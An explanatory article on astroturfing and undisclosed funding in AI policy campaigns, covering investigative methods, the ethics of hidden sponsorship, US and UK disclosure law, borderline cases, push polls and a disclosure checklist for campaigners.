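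Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but it is hard to reconcile with the group's website, which lists accountability and transparency as its first policy issue. Leading the Future's super PAC names all its donors, although the group's non-profit arm doesn't have to name its own.

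This is a fault, but it isn't astroturfing. Public First Action speaks under its own name, two former members of Congress lead it, and its advertisements are clearly not the work of unconnected citizens.

Public First Action's language comes closer to astroturfing. The group has described its work as a fight against "Big Tech", when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a technology company worth $380 billion. A voter hearing that slogan could easily conclude that no technology company was paying for it. The group might answer that it is fighting the companies that oppose regulation, and that Anthropic says it wants scrutiny of every AI developer, including itself. Its opponents say that the rules it wants would favour Anthropic. The slogan is misleading spin, but not concealment, because anyone could look up the donation.

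### How investigators find them

*Advertising libraries* are the easiest place to start. Google and Meta publish data on political advertisements, including roughly how much each one cost and how many views it had. Transformer used this data to estimate the cost of the supporter list. The libraries don't include money that an agency pays directly to an influencer, because it never passes through the platform's advertising system.

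Filings with the Federal Election Commission show money that enters or leaves a super PAC, even when the organisation at the other end can keep its donors secret. They revealed that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. They can also be used to work out the least that hidden donors must have given a group, as in the calculation for Public First Action. This minimum is the total the group has passed to super PACs minus the most its named donors could have contributed.

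*Shared vendors* connect operations that look separate. Model Republic came across Targeted Victory twice in a month, the second time in the Acutus case, and one redirect address linked thousands of posts to Urban Legend. But a vendor has many clients, and Urban Legend's campaigns sometimes conflict with one another, so two influencers who use its links may be working for different people.

*Repeated scripts* are a good reason to look for evidence of payment, but they are too weak to justify alleging it. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* describes accounts that argued in similar words that Trump's decision preserved American dominance in AI hardware. Sincere supporters copy slogans too, and advocacy groups of every kind give them text to copy. Suppose a researcher screens 10,000 accounts for copied wording, 100 of which are paid. If the screen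 catches 90 of the paid accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag 288 accounts, and fewer than a third of those will be paid.

In several of these cases, the first lead came from insiders or from people the operations had approached. SM4 wrote to a journalist who specialises in paid influencers. Acutus wrote to a lawyer at an advocacy group, who thought the email looked odd and passed it on. The coalition wrote to child-safety campaigners, some of whom cared a great deal about OpenAI's involvement. These leads took little detective work, which suggests that a more careful operation could escape notice for a long time.

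Investigators should save copies of everything before asking for comment. Cybernews reports that Urban Legend appeared to change its redirect system after the Midas Project contacted it. Asking for comment is still worthwhile, both because it is fair and because the replies provided the most useful evidence about Acutus and the anonymous accounts.

### Why nobody knows how common it is

Five of the six industry cases have some connection to Leading the Future or its non-profit arm, though the Urban Legend campaigns are linked mainly by one labelled post. The sixth involves OpenAI. The cases therefore provide evidence mostly about one network and its contractors, and little about the many companies and trade associations that also lobby on AI.

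Investigators have also given the two sides different amounts of attention. The Midas Project exists to watch the AI industry. Transformer has criticised groups on both sides. On the safety side it found hidden donors rather than invented people, but a study of campaign filings wouldn't uncover an anonymous account. Suppose one group in ten on each side runs a fake-supporter operation, and investigators look closely at 40 industry groups and five safety groups. They would expect to catch about four industry groups, but would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding none on the safety side, even though the practice was equally common.

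Unfounded accusations make astroturfing harder to count. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everybody, the enormous reach of his message prompted conspiracy theories. Obsolete answers that no astroturf campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day. This defence is weak because reach doesn't show whether a message is sincere, and money can spread a sincere message as well as a false one. A better answer is that the accusers need evidence that somebody arranged or paid for the message. The Dossier's charge against Humans First needs similar evidence, because outside money doesn't make a group's supporters fake.

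The Urban Legend data comes closest to covering both sides, because the tracking links reveal campaigns regardless of the client. Model Republic found that only three of at least two dozen AI campaigns, or at most about one in eight, promoted articles with a cautious or pro-safety message. That fraction doesn't measure the safety side's share of covert influence, because Urban Legend works with right-wing influencers. A safety group that wanted to reach Democrats would have hired another firm, and nobody has published a similar trace of that firm's links.

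## Keeping a campaign open about who is behind it

A campaign should tell people who is paying for a message if knowing would change how they judge it. American federal law often doesn't require this. For example, a non-profit can pay a popular video maker to support an AI safety bill without either of them mentioning the money. Campaigners therefore have to decide many of their own disclosure rules, and people who believe they are preventing a catastrophe may be tempted to make them loose.

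### Why hidden support wrongs the people who see it

Legislators and voters treat visible support as evidence of what other people think. A representative can't ask every constituent about a bill, so she infers their views from letters, rallies and endorsements, and she learns most from supporters who seem to have nothing to gain. *The Industry Behind Turbotax's Astroturfing*, by the sociologist Edward Walker (2014), describes a campaign by the tax software company Intuit against plans to spare Americans from filing their own returns. Intuit and its allies used consultants to recruit civil rights officials and religious leaders, who argued that the change could hurt disadvantaged people. Legislators who would have discounted Intuit's opinion might well listen to these recruits.

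Hiding the organiser of a letter campaign can mislead a representative about what her constituents want. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that most of them want an AI safety law, and then receives 200 letters in favour. If she considers that many letters six times as likely when most constituents want the law as when they don't, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 72%. But if a consultant would have produced the letters whatever her constituents thought, the letters are not evidence of their views, and her estimate should have stayed at 30%.

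A campaign that sends a legislator manufactured letters wrongs her even if the law it wants is a good one. She is entitled to consider whether the public wants the law as well as whether it is good. The campaign misled her about what the public wants because it didn't trust her to make the right decision if she knew the truth. It also wronged the constituents who wrote to her unprompted, because she can't tell their letters from the manufactured ones.

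Fake letters in favour of safety rules mislead a legislator about how much people care, even if she correctly concludes from them that most Americans want such rules. Polls already show how many people agree. Letters add information about how strongly they feel, because each writer has apparently taken some trouble.

### What happens when the sponsor comes to light

Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* uses interviews, surveys and public records to study the consulting firms that sell this kind of public participation. Nearly 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, appeared on at least one firm's client list. Much of the work is legitimate, and Walker finds that the unethical kind is often ineffective, partly because journalists and advocacy groups expose it. His evidence probably understates how well deception works, because the most successful operations are never discovered.

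Experiments give a better idea of how exposing a fake campaign affects trust. *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) used a Swiss case from 2013, when a job advertisement sought students to pose online as "critical citizens" and argue against limits on executive pay. Business students at a German university read about either this operation or a genuine citizens' campaign. They considered the organisation behind the fake campaign barely trustworthy, and trusted it even less if they thought the practice was common. The study had only 82 usable answers, and because the students read an explicit account of the deception, the result mostly confirms that people dislike being deceived.

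*Poisoning the Well*, by Walker and a colleague, reports two experiments in which participants learned that a local advocacy group was a front, for a corporation in one and for a think tank in the other. Trust in advocacy groups in general fell significantly in both. An AI safety group that hides its sponsor therefore risks damaging the reputation of honest groups too.

Neither study shows that exposure would reduce support for a law. Coppock's experiments suggest that people can dislike a messenger and still shift their views towards the message. But a warning about AI depends unusually heavily on trust, because most people can't check the danger for themselves.

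### Three defences of secrecy

Donors may face retaliation if a campaign names them. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled in *NAACP v. Alabama* that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names had become public had faced threats and lost jobs. An engineer who gives money to a group that criticises her employer could fear similar retaliation.

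This is a good reason to withhold a sponsor's name, but not to hide that the sponsor exists. A campaign could say that three donors provided most of its money, that it won't name them, and that none of them works for or invests in an AI company. Outsiders can't check that statement, though, and a donor with a commercial motive could use the same excuse. An independent auditor would help a little. A campaign could also protect small donors while naming anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its budget, because a donor that large could influence its positions by threatening to leave. But the largest donors may also be the most likely targets. If so, the campaign has to name them, do without their money or accept some distrust.

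Campaigners also defend astroturfing by pointing out that their opponents do it. If an industry group manufactures 10,000 letters and safety campaigners send 500 genuine ones, the honest side appears to have a twentieth of the support. But sending fake letters in response would deceive the legislator, who has done nothing wrong. The campaign can instead expose the industry group's letters and show her a poll of her district. It can also do anything its opponents do openly, such as buying advertisements and paying organisers. None of this helps if the vote takes place before the fake letters are exposed, so an honest campaign may sometimes lose a vote it could have won by cheating.

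Being open about trying to persuade people can reduce their trust in a campaign, even when it has no dishonest opponent. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, British and American participants considered outreach that openly aimed to persuade them less acceptable than outreach meant to inform them, and more damaging to trust in the organisation. They also thought worse of outreach by a chatbot than by a person. The study didn't test how people react when they discover that outreach presented as information was meant to persuade them.

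The last defence of astroturfing is that catastrophic stakes excuse deception. If a fake campaign reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, which seems to outweigh a legislator's right to accurate letters.

That calculation assumes the deception helps. Suppose it raises a law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point if it stays secret and lowers it by 5 if it comes out. On average, it then helps only if the chance of exposure is below one in six, and the people estimating that chance are the ones who want to go ahead. Their opponents can make the same argument, because someone who thinks that slowing AI would delay cures for millions of patients, or hand military power to China, also believes the stakes are enormous. If everyone with such a belief may invent supporters, visible support stops being evidence of public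 opinion, and genuine public alarm about AI would be ignored too.

This reply is weakest when exposure is very unlikely and the benefit is nearly certain, because someone who judges actions only by their consequences would have to approve of the deception. Most people accept lying in some emergencies, but they usually imagine a single lie with an immediate and obvious effect. A campaign that lasts for years has time to persuade people honestly, and its organisers can seldom know that one fake letter will decide the outcome.

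### What the law requires and leaves open

American law is stricter about paid endorsements of a chatbot than about paid advocacy on chatbot laws. Staff guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, says that people who endorse a product should disclose a connection to the seller if a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect it and it would affect how people judge the endorsement. According to the same guidance, the FTC has no jurisdiction over political advertisements. So these rules apply if an AI company pays a creator to call its chatbot safe, but probably not if it pays her to oppose a safety bill.

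Federal Election Commission (FEC) rules generally require a public communication to say who paid for it if a political committee made it, it expressly calls for a federal candidate's election or defeat, or it asks for contributions (FEC, *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers*, 2022). A non-profit's advertisement that only urges Congress to pass an AI law usually meets none of these conditions.

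The FEC's rule on online political advertising doesn't cover payments to creators, even when they talk about candidates. *Technological Modernization* (2024), which took effect in March 2024, updated the definitions for online advertising. In a statement published by the FEC (2023), a commissioner explained that the rule covers money paid to a platform to boost a post but deliberately leaves out money paid to an individual to create or share one. Two other commissioners voted for the rule but said in their own statement, also published by the FEC, that it had missed "a golden opportunity" to deal with paid influencers.

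Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the FEC to close this gap. It traces the exemption to 2006, when the FEC declined to make bloggers disclose payments, largely because campaigns already reported them. The petition argues that this reasoning no longer holds because campaigns pay agencies, which pay the creators. For example, the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to one marketing agency, but a voter couldn't connect that money to any particular post.

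| Activity in the United States | Does federal law make the sponsor visible to the audience? |
|---|---|
| An AI company pays a creator to praise its product | Yes, under FTC rules |
| A super PAC buys an online advertisement | Yes, under FEC rules |
| A super PAC pays a creator to post about a candidate | No; the payment appears in its filings, often under an agency's name |
| A non-profit pays a creator to post about an AI bill | Probably not |
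| A non-profit organises letters to Congress | Generally not |

The gap in the last row is an old one. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Law Allows Astroturf Roots Cover-Up* (2009) describes a coal industry campaign that sent members of Congress forged letters in the names of minority and community organisations. Federal lobbying law at the time did not require disclosure of who funded such campaigns. Walker says the consultants who organise them were still generally unregulated at the federal level in 2014, on free speech grounds.

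Dark-money groups such as Public First Action are organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which lets them keep their donors secret but doesn't require it. Any of them could publish its donors at any time. Transformer argues that the secrecy matters less when the money pays for polling or educational events than when it is passed on to super PACs.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has recently been barely able to enforce even the existing election rules. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reports that the FEC has only two of its six commissioners and needs four to open an investigation, impose a fine or write a rule. It closed 180 cases in the year before it lost its quorum in May 2025. Since then it has voted to resolve none, and its backlog has doubled to 307. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled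 as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the FEC had gone 19 months without a quorum, the longest in half a century. Weber (2026), in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission’s Dark Money Loophole*, proposes borrowing the Federal Trade Commission's rules and applying them to political posts, but the FEC couldn't adopt them without new commissioners.

A few states go further. California requires creators to label sponsored political posts and say who paid for them, and the political group must tell creators about this requirement. The Los Angeles Times' *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $5,000 per violation. The largest fees are far higher. The creator Carlos Eduardo Espina said Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid him $400,000, though his role as an adviser was public.

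In Britain, the Elections Act 2022 requires paid online political advertisements to carry an *imprint*, a notice naming the promoter and anyone the promoter is acting for. The requirement applies all year, but only to material meant to influence support for parties, candidates, elected office-holders or the sides in a referendum. An advertisement telling voters to reject an MP who opposes AI rules would need an imprint, while one that only explains the dangers of AI probably wouldn't.

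Organisations that aren't parties must register with the Electoral Commission if they spend more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning before a general election, and larger spenders must also report donations. Campaigning can be regulated even if it doesn't name a party, for example if it asks people to vote for candidates who support AI safety. British law also bans political advertising on television and radio, including advertisements that aim to change the law. The Advertising Standards Authority's rules require advertisements to be recognisable as advertising, but don't cover those whose main function is to influence voters in an election or referendum.

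### Five hard cases

*Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the citizens who take part are authentic from whether the organisation that sponsors them is sincere. This helps with borderline cases, because real citizens can have a sponsor that conceals its involvement.

Suppose a campaign spends $50,000 on advertisements, 5 million people see them, 50,000 sign up, and 600 of those later attend a meeting. Advertising for supporters is legitimate, but calling them "grassroots" would be misleading, as it was for Build American AI's list. Because 99% of the people who saw the advertisements didn't join, the total depends more on the budget than on public feeling. The campaign could honestly say that 50,000 people joined after seeing its advertisements and that 600 of them have since attended a meeting. It should also state its position clearly on the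 sign-up page, or it can't claim that the people who signed up agreed with it.

**Template letters.** The word "astroturfing" supposedly comes from a dispute in 1985, when, according to Alloing and colleagues, Senator Lloyd Bentsen received a pile of letters opposing a tax increase on alcohol and dismissed them as "generated mail". A template letter is harmless if the sender has read it, agrees with it and sends it under her own name, because a congressional office can recognise identical letters and judge them accordingly. It becomes deceptive if the campaign uses an AI model to rewrite 2,000 copies so that each looks like one person's own work. The senders would still hold the opinions, but they would not have made the effort that makes a personal letter persuasive. Sending a letter in someone's name without their permission is forgery.

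Espina wrote that nobody buys his opinion, and many paid creators could truthfully say the same. Another creator, quoted in Campaign Legal Center's petition, said he decides whether to disclose a payment based partly on how far he would have made the post anyway. The FTC rejects that reasoning in its guidance on products. A hunter who reviews knives that manufacturers gave him should disclose the gifts even if they don't affect his judgement, because knowing about them may affect how viewers judge the review.

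Sincere posts can still give a false picture of opinion. Suppose 50 creators support an AI bill, 50 oppose it, and each posts about it once. If a campaign pays 20 of the supporters to post five more times each, the public sees 150 posts in favour and 50 against, although the creators are evenly divided and all sincere. Viewers can correct for this only if each paid post names the sponsor. The FTC advises disclosure every time, since a viewer may have missed the earlier posts. Creators also need to know who is ultimately paying. In a 2024 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that Russian state media employees had paid nearly $10 million to a company whose influencers didn't know they were promoting Russian messages.

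**Campaigning on jobs when the main concern is extinction.** Message tests give campaigners who worry mainly about extinction a reason to talk about jobs. Doing so is honest if they believe what they say about jobs and the law they propose would help workers. It would be dishonest to promote outside safety tests as protection against unemployment, because a model could pass every test and still replace workers. Each advertisement need not list every motive, but a campaign should state its main concern plainly on its website and never deny it when asked.

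A campaign can find out whether its motive matters to people by disclosing it to a randomly chosen half of a survey sample. Suppose 60% of those who read only about jobs support the campaign, compared with 48% of those who also learn that the organisers mainly fear extinction. The motive would then clearly be affecting people's judgement, so the campaign should mention it early. People can reasonably react this way even if the proposed law is the same, because the organisers' motive is a clue to what they will ask for next.

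A campaign can give Republicans and Democrats different reasons to support a law, as long as the reasons are true and its description of the law stays the same. For example, it can tell Republicans that the law would keep weapons from terrorists and Democrats that it would make companies accountable. It can't tell Republicans that the law would leave companies alone and Democrats that it would bring them under control. Publishing every advertisement in one place would let each side see what the campaign is telling the other, which would make contradictions harder to hide.

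### Polls as publicity

A campaign can also misrepresent public opinion with a poll. A *push poll* is political telemarketing disguised as research, usually to spread damaging claims. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, doesn't regard it as a poll. For example, a campaign might text 200,000 people in Ohio to ask whether they would still vote for a senator if they knew she had "let AI companies gamble with your children's lives".

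A genuine message test may also contain harsh claims, so the number of people surveyed is a better clue than the tone of the questions. About 1,070 respondents give a margin of error of 3 points, and no campaign needs the 0.2-point margin that 200,000 would give. AAPOR's other warning signs include a very short questionnaire about a single candidate or issue, no questions about age or other characteristics, and a caller who won't name the organisation responsible. The claims in a message test should still be true, because respondents may believe them even if the sample is small.

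AAPOR's code of ethics requires pollsters who release results to disclose who sponsored and conducted the survey, whom they questioned and how they found them, the dates, the sample size, the weighting and the precision. They must also publish the exact wording of the questions, including any earlier question or instruction that could have influenced the answers. Readers can then see that "84% want Congress to act" came after a sentence asserting the danger, although disclosure doesn't make a slanted question neutral. The code also expects pollsters to correct the record if a client distorts their findings. In Britain, members of the British Polling Council must publish the relevant tables when a client makes results public.

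Disclosure rules don't stop a campaign from releasing only the results it likes. Suppose opinion on a bill is evenly split in ten congressional districts, and a campaign polls 400 people in each. On average, the most favourable of the ten polls will show about 54% in favour, and there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant majority. The campaign could publish that poll with every detail AAPOR asks for without telling readers about the other nine.

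A campaign should decide which poll results to publish before it sees them. It can announce that it will release every wave of its tracking poll, good or bad. It doesn't have to publish private message tests, because doing so would help its opponents. But if it quotes one figure from a private survey as evidence of what the public thinks, it should release all the questions on that subject and say how many similar polls it has run.

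### A checklist before release

| Subject | What the campaign should do | When it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Name the organisation and its main funders, or say that it is withholding names and why | The message works only if people don't know who is behind it |
| Payment | Name the sponsor in every paid post, where viewers can see it without clicking | The contract forbids the creator to disclose the payment |
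| Script | Say when the campaign supplied the words, and let people change or refuse them | The speaker would have to claim an experience or belief that isn't theirs |
| Supporter counts | Say how people joined, what they agreed to and how many have done anything since | Some of the names are invented, duplicated or used without permission |
| Poll release | Publish the sponsor, method, full wording and all results on the subject | The headline would change if readers saw the questions or polls left out |
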